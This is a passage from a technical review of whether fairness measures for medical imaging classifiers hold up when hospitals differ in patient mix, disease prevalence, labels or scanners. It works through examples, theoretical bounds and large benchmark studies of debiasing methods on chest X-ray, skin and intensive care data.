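In an invented example, a classifier detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, in both younger and older patients. At the source hospital, 20% of each age group is ill. At the target hospital, 40% of older patients are ill, but images of ill patients and images of healthy patients each look the same as they did at the source hospital. The last column adds a new scanner on which the classifier detects only 70% of ill older patients.

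| | Younger patients | Older, source | Older, more disease | Older, more disease and new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 24% | 24% | 38% | 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 84% | 82% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill. With π for the prevalence in a subgroup, and TPR and FPR for its true-positive and false-positive rates, the last two rows follow from

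$$\text{flagged} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\text{flagged}}.$$

When disease becomes more common among older patients, the equalized odds gap stays at zero, because the true positive rate is calculated only among ill patients and the false positive rate only among healthy ones. Demographic parity fails because the classifier now flags 24% of younger patients and 38% of older ones. A positive result is also correct less often for younger patients (67%) than for older ones (84%).

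The scores also lose their calibration. By Bayes' rule, this kind of shift multiplies every older patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8), or about 2.7. An older patient with a score of 0.30 now has a 53% risk of disease.

The new scanner then opens a 10-point gap in true-positive rates. It also shrinks the demographic parity gap from 14 points to 10 and brings the two predictive values slightly closer together. Someone monitoring only those two measures would see an improvement, even though the classifier now misses 1.5 times as many ill older patients as before.

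A change in disease frequency leaves equalized odds unaffected only if the threshold stays fixed, and the F1 rule can move the threshold. If the disease in the earlier three-score example became rarer and affected 5% of both subgroups, the rule would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The gap in false-negative rates would then grow from 27.5 to almost 34 points without any change in the images.

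The invariance also requires labels to mean the same thing at both hospitals. The single arrow S → Y covers changes in both disease frequency and labelling, but the two affect equalized odds differently. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) separates the underlying condition, which shapes the image, from the recorded label, which may be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and the target hospital's labels wrongly mark 80 of the 800 healthy ones as ill. The classifier flags 160 of the truly ill and, if its errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, 8 of the mislabelled. Its measured true-positive rate is therefore 168 out of 280, or 60%, instead of 80%. The patients and images are the same, but anyone who trusts the labels will see a 20-point gap. The datasets in which "No Finding" rules out different lists of diseases could produce such gaps.

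### Testing which arrows are present

Schrouff and colleagues test each variable in the graph for a direct arrow from S to find out what has changed. Simply comparing each variable between the two datasets would be misleading, because a change in one variable also changes the variables it affects. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at both hospitals, but 80% of patients are young at the source and only 40% at the target. The overall disease frequency is then 14% at the source and 22% at the target, although there is no arrow from S to Y.

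Their remedy is to weight the patients so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution in both datasets. If younger and older patients count equally in the example, the frequency is 20% at both hospitals and the apparent shift vanishes. For a variable U with direct causes pa(U), the weights are

$$w_s \propto \frac{1}{P(\text{pa}(U) \mid S = s)}.$$

To estimate the weights, the researchers train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients using only the direct causes. They then compare the weighted averages of U in the two datasets with a t-test, and repeat the procedure on resampled data to get a p-value. An image has too many dimensions for this test, so they first reduce it to the outputs of a diagnostic model trained on the source. The test cannot detect any difference that this reduction discards, and it needs labelled patients from the target hospital.

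The researchers checked the test on their dermatology data. When they compared random parts of the source data with each other, it found a false difference in 2% to 8.5% of comparisons; the intended rate was 5%. When they removed cases until the average acne patient was about 10 years older, the test correctly found changes in age and acne frequency, and none in the images.

A third check is less reassuring than they suggest. They randomly shuffled the diagnoses, and the test detected the change in 19 of 27 skin conditions but found no change in the images. They count the image result as correct because they had not altered any image, but shuffling did change which images go with each diagnosis. The condition for equalized odds rules out exactly this kind of change, and a comparison of averages missed it.

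A significant result also doesn't show how much each change contributes to the drop in performance. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates these contributions for segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. It reweights training images to estimate how performance would change if, for example, only the annotation style differed. The share it assigns to each change depends on the order in which the changes are introduced, so the method has to evaluate many combinations of them.

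### Dermatology: an age gap that appears at new clinics

Schrouff and colleagues' skin classifier ranks 26 common conditions and an "other" category, using one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. Its top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right condition is among the first three. The researchers trained it ten times on cases from the US teledermatology service and averaged the results. Besides the Colombian cases, they tested it on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

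| Age | US (source) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap (points) | 1.05 | 12.86 | 21.3 |

Accuracy fell in every age group, but the loss in Colombia was almost three times as large for the oldest patients as for the youngest, and the age gap grew twelvefold. The same change of clinic had little effect on the gaps by sex and skin type. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points in the US data and 0.8 in Colombia. The largest gap by skin type went from 6 points to 5.5, though the two darkest types had only 53 cases in the US test data and 131 in Colombia.

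The weighted tests found all three kinds of shift between the US and Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 rather than 40, though the proportions of women and men were similar. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency. The images also differed, even after weighting for diagnosis and demographics. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 25 of the 27 categories differed in frequency, and cancers such as melanoma were more common. Some of the labels in that data came from biopsies, while the US labels came from clinicians' readings.

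Part of the age gap could come from the mix of conditions. Accuracy is an average over all conditions, so an age group with more hard-to-recognize ones scores lower even if the classifier handles each condition as well as before. But the mix doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. For seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia, against the overall trend, but not in the US data. This comparison is based on small numbers, however.

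Training the classifier on more varied data, from both the US and Australia, brought its overall performance in Colombia closer to its performance on the source data but barely changed the age gap there. Measured by how often the top-ranked condition was right, the gap was 11.4 points, compared with about 11.5 points without the Australian data.

### Intensive care: a correction that backfires

Schrouff and colleagues predict long intensive care stays with a model that uses 59,351 features, including laboratory results, vital signs and treatments. The data came from 17,641 patients in general units and 10,442 in cardiac units. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the target units, at 79.7% compared with 78.6%, so checking overall accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem.

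| Age | General units (source) | Cardiac units (target) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

These are the accuracies before post-processing for equalized odds by age, which almost closed the accuracy gap in the general units but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The researchers also tried post-processing for demographic parity, which removed the demographic parity gap in the general units. In the cardiac units, that gap went from 0.066 to 0.078, a difference within the margin of error.

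Post-processing of this kind uses source patients' scores to fit an adjustment for each age group. The adjustment remains correct only if, within each age group, patients with long stays and patients without them each have the same distribution of scores as in the source data. The cardiac units violated this requirement in several ways. Their patients were older, and 65% were men, compared with 50% in the general units. The weighted tests also found differences in five of 30 pre-existing conditions and in the treatments patients received.

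The tests found no direct effect of the unit on laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or on length of stay (p = 0.18). These results are weak evidence of stability. The classifier used to compute the weights distinguished general from cardiac patients with 87.2% accuracy, so the two groups overlapped little and the weighted comparison relied on relatively few patients. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the test may have lacked statistical power. The records also omit the reason for admission, which probably affects every variable in the graph.

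### What the existing guarantees assume

No method can guarantee fairness at a new hospital from source data alone without further assumptions. Singh and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the target hospital mismeasures a feature X for one subgroup only. The attribute A is 0 or 1, and

$$X = A + \gamma S A + \text{noise},$$

where γ is the size of the measurement error. A linear model that predicts the outcome as β₀ + β₁X + β₂A has an average difference between subgroups of β₁(1 + γS) + β₂. On the source, where S = 0, the choice β₂ = −β₁ makes this exactly zero. On the target the difference becomes γβ₁. The source data hold no information about γ, so the difference could be of any size.

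Each existing guarantee assumes that some part of the data stays fixed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* assumes that only subgroup sizes and disease frequency change, though frequency may change by a different amount in each subgroup. Equalized odds then carries over exactly. Demographic parity holds both before and after the shift only if the change in prevalence multiplied by (TPR − FPR) is the same in both subgroups. In the worked example, a 20-point rise in prevalence among older patients would need a 20-point rise among younger ones. The same limit applies to representations that have the same distribution in every subgroup, because they produce demographic parity. Predictive values stay equal only if the odds of disease change by the same factor in both subgroups.

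The paper also offers a correction for developers who must satisfy demographic parity. It needs the target patients' images and attributes, but not their diagnoses. The first step estimates each subgroup's new prevalence, for instance by solving the formula for the flagged share:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For the older patients in the example, (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.70 gives the correct prevalence of 40%. The second step uses Bayes' rule to adjust each score to the new prevalence, and the third sets a threshold for each subgroup so that the classifier flags the same share of both subgroups.

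In simulated data where the prevalences in two subgroups changed from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%, this procedure reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0. Accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 81.0%. Most of the benefit came from the thresholds, since equalizing the flagged shares without correcting the scores reduced the gap to 2.3 points. The equalized odds gap, measured here as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, rose from 0.03 to 0.15. The procedure is therefore a poor choice for diagnosis, because it worsens equalized odds, which the shift alone would not have changed.

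The evidence for the theory comes from simulations and from data on income, reoffending and the use of medical care, not from images. The researchers created the shift in the income data by resampling, which kept the distribution of features the same among people with the same outcome and sex. This test confirms the algebra, but it can't show how often two real hospitals differ only in prevalence.

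Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, make the opposite assumption. They compute the largest fairness gap over all distributions within a distance δ of the observed data. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Because they forbid any change in a person's attribute or outcome, prevalence stays fixed and only the features move, as with a new scanner. If P(a,y) is the share of people with attribute *a* and outcome *y*, the permitted distributions Q satisfy

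$$\sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\, W_q^q\big(Q_{a,y}, P_{a,y}\big) \le \delta^q.$$

Fixing the prevalence doesn't limit the certificate for equalized odds, since neither the true-positive rate nor the false-positive rate depends on it. Small subgroups are a bigger problem. If a minority's ill patients make up 2% of the data, their term W has a weight of only 0.02 in the sum and can reach 50 times δ^q. The certificate therefore has to allow for far larger changes in their images than in the majority's. Someone also has to choose δ before seeing data from the new hospital.

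Singh and colleagues instead rely on knowledge of the causal graph. Their method picks a set of features V that satisfies the condition for the chosen fairness measure and also Y ⊥ S | V, which means that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals. It then trains a classifier on only those features, with a fairness constraint on the source data. For demographic parity, equal true-positive rates or equal true-negative rates, they prove that this classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier across all targets that meet the two conditions. The theorem does not cover equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

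In a simulated flu diagnosis, the sites differed in their age mix and in how well they measured body temperature. A classifier with all the features lost accuracy as the differences between sites grew. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but increased the equalized odds violation. Also adding a fairness constraint on the source solved both problems. When the sites differed only slightly, however, these precautions reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

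They also applied the method to about 24,000 intensive care patients, predicting acute kidney injury with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the target data, they deleted half of the results of a blood test that helps detect the condition, and in the source data, they removed half of the women. A classifier trained without the blood test and with a fairness constraint reduced the fairness violation on the target by 47% and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.8%. The researchers acknowledge that both changes were artificial and that all the patients came from one database. Checking the conditions requires labelled target patients, except for demographic parity.

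The method also doesn't suit images well. It works by leaving out features that change between hospitals, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning, and a new scanner changes every pixel. Schrouff and colleagues worked out which inputs remain in the simple graph for diagnosis, and found that the image stays usable only if nothing but the patient mix changes. If only the images change, the method would have to predict disease from age and sex alone. If only disease frequency changes, no usable input remains, even though the equalized odds gap would survive. This is because the method also requires equal risk for equal features, which protects accuracy rather than fairness.

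Chen and colleagues give up exact invariance and ask how much a gap can grow if the shift stays within a limit. When only disease frequency changes, by at most B_g in subgroup *g*, the demographic parity gap between two subgroups satisfies

$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_S + \sum_g B_g\,\big|\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g\big|.$$

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 points, which equals the actual gap. But if prevalence also rose by 20 points among younger patients, the bound would be 28 points while the actual gap stayed at zero, because the formula uses the size of each change but not its direction. The bound is also looser for a more accurate classifier, meaning one with a larger difference between TPR and FPR.

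A second bound covers covariate shift, in which different kinds of images become more common but a given image carries the same risk as before. Let ω_g(x) be the ratio of an image's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, within subgroup *g*, and β_g the share of the subgroup flagged on the source. Then

$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_S + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g (1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}(\omega_g)}.$$

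If one type of image rises from 20% to 40% of a subgroup's images, the variance of ω is 0.25. With 24% of the subgroup flagged, the gap could grow by up to 21 points. The bound becomes useless if the target includes a type of image that never occurs in the source, because ω then has no finite value. A new machine could well produce such images.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1.6 million US census records, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and sex as the attribute. Changes from 2014 to 2018 looked mostly like a shift in the frequency of the outcome, and the bound for that kind of shift overestimated how much the gap grew but had the right order of magnitude. Differences between states looked mostly like covariate shift, and there the bound for demographic parity was informative for only some choices of threshold.

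### Why compound shifts defeat most guarantees

A compound shift changes several parts of the data at once, as in both of the medical cases in Schrouff and colleagues' paper. A single event can cause one. For example, a new imaging device produces different images, and if it also lets people get scans who previously couldn't, it changes the patient mix and the disease frequency as well.

The equalized odds gap still carries over when the patient mix and disease frequency both change, as long as ill and healthy patients in each subgroup look the same as before. If the images also change, neither gap is guaranteed to carry over. The exact result for prevalence shifts no longer applies, and the feature selection method has no inputs left to use.

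Adding up the bounds doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues state that their bounds cannot be combined without information about the step between the two shifts. For a change in prevalence followed by a change in images, that means knowing how the classifier behaves at a hospital with the new prevalence and the old images, and no such hospital exists.

Developers also can't tell from the source data which arrows a new hospital will add to the causal diagram. Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. In their examples, Alzheimer's disease is more common among older patients because age is a risk factor, while a skin disease may appear more common in one racial group because the groups have unequal access to a clinic. The association with age should persist at another hospital, but the association with race should disappear wherever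 access is equal.

Unlabelled images from the target hospital don't show whether only prevalence has changed or the true-positive rate has changed too. In the last column of the worked example, the classifier flags 34% of older patients, of whom 40% are ill, and its true-positive rate has fallen to 70%. A developer who assumes that only prevalence has changed would keep the true-positive rate at 80% and calculate a prevalence of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 34%. Both explanations fit the same share of flagged patients, but the equalized odds gap is zero under the developer's assumption and actually 10 points. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients to tell which explanation is right.

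## Large tests of debiased classifiers on unseen hospitals

Theory guarantees little under compound shifts, so researchers have to measure whether fairness carries over between hospitals. Two teams have trained thousands of networks and measured their fairness gaps on data from elsewhere. Both found that the gap on the source data poorly predicts the gap on the target data, even when the source gap is small. They disagree about whether debiasing works even on the source data.

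### Eleven training methods on ten datasets

Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models for their benchmark. Its ten public datasets include chest X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images, CT scans and brain MRI, and range in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They considered four sensitive attributes, one at a time: age, sex, race and skin type.

Six of the eleven methods are ordinary training (ERM), resampling, GroupDRO, SWAD, and the disentanglement methods ODR and EnD. Among the other five, domain-independent training gives each subgroup its own final classifier on top of a shared network. LAFTR and LNL train the representation to hide the sensitive attribute, much as DANN does. CFair is designed to align the subgroups' representations among patients with the same diagnosis. SAM, like SWAD, searches for weights in a flat region of the loss.

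Every method used ResNet-18, which has far fewer layers than DenseNet-121, and got 20 search runs to find good settings for each combination of dataset and attribute. The researchers then repeated each experiment with three random seeds and compared the methods on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst subgroup, and the gap between the best and worst subgroups.

Each search produces many candidate models, and Zong and colleagues compared three rules for choosing one. The usual rule is to choose the model with the best overall performance on validation data. The minimax Pareto rule is to discard every model that another one matches or beats in all subgroups, then choose the remaining model whose worst subgroup does best. The third rule is to choose the model closest to a hypothetical ideal that reaches the best AUROC seen for each subgroup.

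The selection rule mattered even without debiasing. Among ERM models on 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, the Pareto rule ranked significantly better than the usual rule for worst-group AUROC (average ranks of 1.49 and 2.53 out of 3). Its loss in overall AUROC was not significant. On a set of about 300 lung CT scans grouped by age, for example, it raised the worst group's AUROC from 57.0 to 65.0 (on a scale of 100) and lowered overall AUROC from 73.9 to 71.9. If a debiasing study selects its own method by worst-group performance and its ERM baseline by overall performance, the method's apparent gain may therefore come from the selection rule.

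The published table behind this comparison contains at least one mistake. For the brain scans grouped by sex, it lists a worst-group AUROC of 78.5 and a gap of 24.9 for the Pareto rule, which would put the best group above the maximum of 100. The main results list a gap of 3.0 for the same model, so correcting the mistake would strengthen the case for the Pareto rule.

### What the rank tests could detect

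To compare the eleven methods, Zong and colleagues selected every model by the Pareto rule and ranked the methods from 1 to 11 on each combination of dataset and attribute. A Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the distance two average ranks must have for the difference to be significant:

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

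where *k* is the number of methods, *N* the number of combinations, and *q* a constant, about 3.22 for eleven methods at the 5% level. The in-distribution comparison had 18 combinations, so two methods had to be about 3.6 ranks apart. The out-of-distribution comparison had only eight, which raises the distance to 5.3.

The table shows the average ranks, with lower numbers being better.

| Method | Worst-group AUROC, source | Worst-group AUROC, target | AUROC gap, source | AUROC gap, target |
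|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.12 | 3.88 | 5.64 | 5.94 |
| Resampling | 6.13 | 5.50 | 7.49 | 5.06 |
| Domain-independent | 7.10 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 4.75 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 6.38 | 5.58 | 8.19 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 7.19 | 6.38 | 6.25 |
| LNL | 7.05 | 7.88 | 5.64 | 4.19 |
| EnD | 8.19 | 6.81 | 5.35 | 5.44 |
| ODR | 4.79 | 5.12 | 5.71 | 4.81 |
| GroupDRO | 5.69 | 8.25 | 5.20 | 7.88 |
| SWAD | 2.79 | 1.75 | 6.41 | 6.00 |
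| SAM | 7.83 | 7.25 | 6.35 | 7.50 |

No method significantly outperformed ERM on any measure in either setting. SWAD ranked first for worst-group and overall AUROC in both, but it led ERM in worst-group AUROC by just over two ranks in each.

The out-of-distribution test could hardly have shown that any debiasing method beat ERM. ERM had an average rank of 3.88 for worst-group AUROC and 5.94 for the AUROC gap. Even a method that came first in all eight combinations would have led ERM by only 2.9 and 4.9 ranks, short of the required 5.3. Eight combinations are therefore too few to prove a benefit, and the result doesn't show that debiasing is useless at new hospitals.

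The eight combinations also come from only two pairs of datasets. Six involve the same two hospitals. The researchers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, then did the reverse, each time for age, sex and race. The other two use brain scans from a single Alzheimer's research project, with training on images from 1.5-tesla scanners and testing on images from 3-tesla scanners, so they test a change of equipment more than a change of hospital.

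The ranks show how unstable fairness gains can be. GroupDRO had the best average rank for the AUROC gap on the source data and the second worst on the target. LAFTR fell from slightly ahead of ERM to last, while resampling rose from last to fourth. Across the eleven methods, source and target ranks correlate at about 0.7 for worst-group AUROC but −0.3 for the AUROC gap. Some of this reversal may arise because the source averages include datasets with no target counterpart.

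The chest X-ray results for age avoid that problem because they test the same models at a new hospital. Within CheXpert, LAFTR halved the AUROC gap between age groups, from 10.3 points to 5.0, and raised the worst group's AUROC from 78.4 to 83.5. Within MIMIC-CXR, it reduced the gap slightly, from 5.3 to 4.9. On the other hospital's data, LAFTR had a larger age gap than ERM in both directions (10.4 points against 8.6, and 7.1 against 6.9) and a lower worst-group AUROC.

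SWAD does well although its training loss ignores the sensitive attribute. The benchmark still used the attribute to decide when to stop training and which model to select, as it did for the other methods. SWAD tends to improve performance for every subgroup, but it can help the better-served ones more, which explains why it ranks below ERM on the gap between subgroups. Zong and colleagues suggest that SWAD performs best because it makes no assumption about where the bias comes from. Resampling addresses unequal numbers of patients and disentanglement addresses misleading correlations, but a real dataset may have both problems along with wrong labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* similarly argues that different causes of bias may need different remedies. If so, a single method is unlikely to perform best on ten datasets with different problems.

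### Thousands of chest X-ray networks on five outside datasets

Yang and colleagues studied fewer methods in much greater depth. On MIMIC-CXR, they trained networks for four tasks ("No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined). They used six training methods: ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN and a moving average of the network's weights. With twelve settings per method and three random seeds, they trained 3,456 networks in total (4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3).

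For each attribute, the fairness gap was the difference in underdiagnosis between two subgroups: patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, Black and white patients, women and men, or Black women and white men. Even the ERM networks used some subgroup information, because training stopped when the worst subgroup's validation AUROC no longer improved.

On held-out MIMIC-CXR patients, ERM left gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For many combinations of task and attribute, several debiasing methods closed most of the gap with little loss of overall AUROC. Resampling helped only in some cases. The researchers found a similar pattern in retinal images, where ERM's false-negative rates for retinopathy differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40. They did not test their retinal or skin-image classifiers on outside data, so their evidence about transfer comes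 only from chest X-rays.

The outside data came from CheXpert, NIH, SIIM, PadChest and VinDr. For every combination of task and attribute, networks with a higher overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher one on the outside data. Fairness gaps carried over less consistently. Of the 16 correlations between gaps on MIMIC-CXR and gaps on the outside data, eight were at least 0.5, three were positive but below 0.5, and five were negative. They ranged from 0.98 for effusion by age to −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race.

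Where the correlation is negative, choosing the fairest network on the source dataset tends to give a less fair one on new data. The p-value of 0.004 for the pneumothorax result implies a sample of about 30 networks, which puts the correlation roughly between −0.73 and −0.17. The fairness gaps themselves are less certain, because only about 75 images in the MIMIC-CXR test set show a pneumothorax in a Black woman.

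Yang and colleagues also looked at networks with the best trade-off between fairness and AUROC, meaning that any network with a smaller fairness gap had a lower AUROC. For cardiomegaly, with gaps measured by race, networks that had the best trade-off on MIMIC-CXR often did not have it on the target data. When the researchers broke down the gaps on the target data, a substantial part came from the shift's unequal effect on the two subgroups in every case they examined.

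### Choosing a model before seeing the target

A developer who has only source data needs a rule for choosing the network that will be fairest on new data. Yang and colleagues tested eight such rules. They first removed any network whose overall AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM network. Under each rule, they then chose the remaining network with the highest or lowest value of one measure on the source data, such as the fairness gap.

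Two of the rules used demographic encoding. To measure it, the researchers froze a trained network and fitted a simple model to predict the patient's subgroup from the network's representation. One rule picked the network with the lowest accuracy on this subgroup prediction, and the other picked the network with the lowest AUROC on it.

A rule's score was the amount by which its chosen network's gap on the target data exceeded that of an "oracle", which uses the target data to pick the network with the smallest gap there. Scores were averaged over 42 combinations of target dataset, task and attribute. Both encoding rules had lower, and therefore better, average scores than the rule that picked the network with the smallest gap on the source data.

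Yang and colleagues then compared the training methods in the same way, taking the network with the smallest source gap from each. DANN, an adversarial method, had the smallest average target gap. This fits the idea that a network can't rely on demographic information it lacks, although they note that a network may encode such information without using it.

These are the study's most practical findings, since any developer can apply them with source data alone, but the evidence for them is weaker than it appears from the p-values.

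### How much the 42 combinations can support

Of the 42 combinations, 16 come from CheXpert, eight each from NIH, PadChest and VinDr, and two from SIIM. Only eight involve race, and all eight test transfer from Boston to Stanford, so DANN could have the best average over the 42 without affecting racial gaps at all.

The 42 combinations come from only five datasets, and two of these, NIH and SIIM, are both from Bethesda and have almost the same mix of ages and sexes. Some of the individual gaps are very uncertain because they are based on so few images. For example, VinDr contains about 45 images with a pneumothorax, of which perhaps two show patients over 80.

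For other analyses, Yang and colleagues merged the five outside datasets into one target, and the 16 correlations appear to come from this merged data. Merging makes the age comparison partly a comparison of hospitals. CheXpert and PadChest contribute 98% of the merged images from patients over 80, while NIH and SIIM contribute 43% of those from patients aged 18 to 40. If a network does badly on NIH images at every age, the merged data will show a gap that disadvantages younger patients, even if no single hospital has one. For race, the other datasets drop out, leaving only CheXpert in the merged target.

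Yang and colleagues set thresholds by applying the F1 rule separately to each dataset. Taken literally, this means that they used diagnoses from the target data to set the target thresholds, but they do not state which patients they used. Their code is public, so other researchers can check this. A hospital that installs a classifier with the developer's threshold could see quite a different gap, and a hospital that wants to set its own threshold needs labelled local data.

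*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) avoids the ambiguity. It sets the threshold for each disease on validation patients, then measures the gap on separate test patients. It picks the threshold that maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (the Youden index). Unlike the F1 threshold, this threshold doesn't move when only the disease frequency changes.

The p-values need the most caution. Yang and colleagues report p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for the rule based on the accuracy of subgroup prediction against the rule based on the smallest source gap, and p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ERM. They resampled their data 1,000 times, computed each rule's average excess gap in every resample, and compared these averages with a rank-sum test. That test treats each resample as a new observation, so resampling 10,000 times would make the p-values even smaller without adding any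 patients or hospitals.

One can estimate from the p-values how far apart the rules were. If each rule contributed 1,000 values, p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ means that a randomly chosen resample for the encoding rule had a lower excess gap than a randomly chosen one for the rule it was compared with about 76% of the time. For DANN against ERM, the figure is about 80%. For the encoding rule based on AUROC, with p = 2 × 10⁻¹², it is only about 59%, not much better than chance.

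These percentages favour the encoding rules and DANN, but not strongly. Comparing the rules within each resample might show a more consistent advantage, because both rules would then be tested on the same patients. To learn whether the advantage would hold at another hospital, researchers would have to treat each hospital as one observation, which would give them at most five.

### Why the studies disagree about the source data

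Zong and colleagues found that no method significantly improved on ERM within the source data, while Yang and colleagues found that several closed the gap between subgroups. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Zong and colleagues ranked methods by AUROC, which depends only on how well the classifier orders patients within each subgroup. Yang and colleagues used error rates, which also depend on where each subgroup's scores lie relative to a shared threshold.

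Suppose the raw scores of healthy and ill patients in subgroup A follow normal distributions with means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. In subgroup B, every score is 0.5 lower. The AUROC is 0.92 in both subgroups, because lowering every score equally doesn't change their order. But with a threshold of 0, the classifier misses 16% of ill patients in A and 31% in B. A method that raises B's scores by 0.5 removes this gap, but a study that measures only the AUROC in each subgroup will show no improvement.

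Ordinary training could easily produce such an offset. In MIMIC-CXR, cardiomegaly appears in 6.8% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 and in 22.9% of those from patients over 80, according to the preprint by Yang and colleagues. A network that can estimate age from the image may learn to give younger patients lower scores, and it will then miss more of the young patients who have the condition. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) likewise finds that differences by race and gender arise at the shared decision threshold.

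The two teams also chose their models differently. Zong and colleagues selected one model per method by worst-group AUROC, not by the size of its gap. Yang and colleagues searched for a small gap among 216 networks for each combination of task and attribute. With that many candidates, some will have a small gap partly by luck.

Finally, the two teams asked different questions, so both can be right. Zong and colleagues tested whether a method is better across many datasets, while Yang and colleagues showed that some method works for a given task on a large dataset. LAFTR, for example, halved the age gap in CheXpert but widened it from 24.9 to 39.0 points on a set of 420 retinal images, and it widened the sex gap on lung CT scans from 0.1 to 8.4 points. The rank test weights these results equally, although the retinal dataset is hundreds of times smaller than CheXpert.

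Newer chest X-ray studies still use different measures. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on the NIH images, including balanced sampling and networks that alter an X-ray to hide the patient's attributes. The spread of AUROC across subgroups did not differ significantly between the strategies (p = 0.32). Worst-group AUROC did differ, and it was lowest for one of the image-altering networks. These results agree with those of Zong and colleagues, but this study too relies on AUROC and tests only within one dataset.

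*CIPHER* (2026) uses synthetic images to help train classifiers on a version of CheXpert, then tests them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. It measures fairness by the largest AUROC gap between subgroups and reports an improvement over another image-generation method. A smaller gap than that method's would not show whether the classifier misses fewer patients in the worst-off subgroup at a fixed threshold, or whether it is fairer than ERM.

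### Skin lesion classifiers on two outside datasets

The strongest test outside radiology controls the make-up of the training data. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) started with 35,884 skin lesion images from the ISIC archive, an international collection. All were taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. The researchers used these images to build seven training sets that ranged from men only to women only. Each set had equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, and equal numbers of patients under and over 60. Three other sets contained mostly younger patients, mostly older patients, or equal numbers from five age groups.

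On each set they trained three versions of a ResNet-50 network. The first only classified lesions as benign or malignant. The second also learned to predict the patient's sex or age, which they hoped would produce more general features. The third was trained adversarially to hide the attribute. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and measured AUROC for each subgroup.

They then applied the networks, without further training, to two outside datasets. PAD-UFES-20 has 1,179 smartphone photographs from Brazil, and DERM7PT has about 1,000 dermatoscope images from Italy. AUROC fell on both, but more on the smartphone photographs.

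The sex gap also changed outside the source data. On ISIC, the source dataset, the adversarial network trained on 95% women had about the same AUROC for both sexes. On both outside datasets, adversarial networks trained mostly on women did better for women than for men, even though one of those datasets, DERM7PT, has images from the same kind of instrument as ISIC's.

This is weaker evidence that a fairness gain was lost. The ordinary network trained on the same 95% mixture also had no sex gap on ISIC, so adversarial training had little to correct. Gaps also didn't always widen on new data. Networks trained only or mainly on men performed clearly better for men on ISIC, but across the training mixtures, results for the two sexes were closer on DERM7PT.

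The results for age differed from those for sex. On ISIC, AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and tended to decline with age, whatever the age mixture of the training data. Neither balancing that data by age nor using the adversarial network removed the pattern. On the smartphone photographs, results were again best for the youngest patients but about equal across the four older groups. The adversarial network also did well for patients aged 51 to 60, so the size of the age gap on these photographs depends on which groups one compares.

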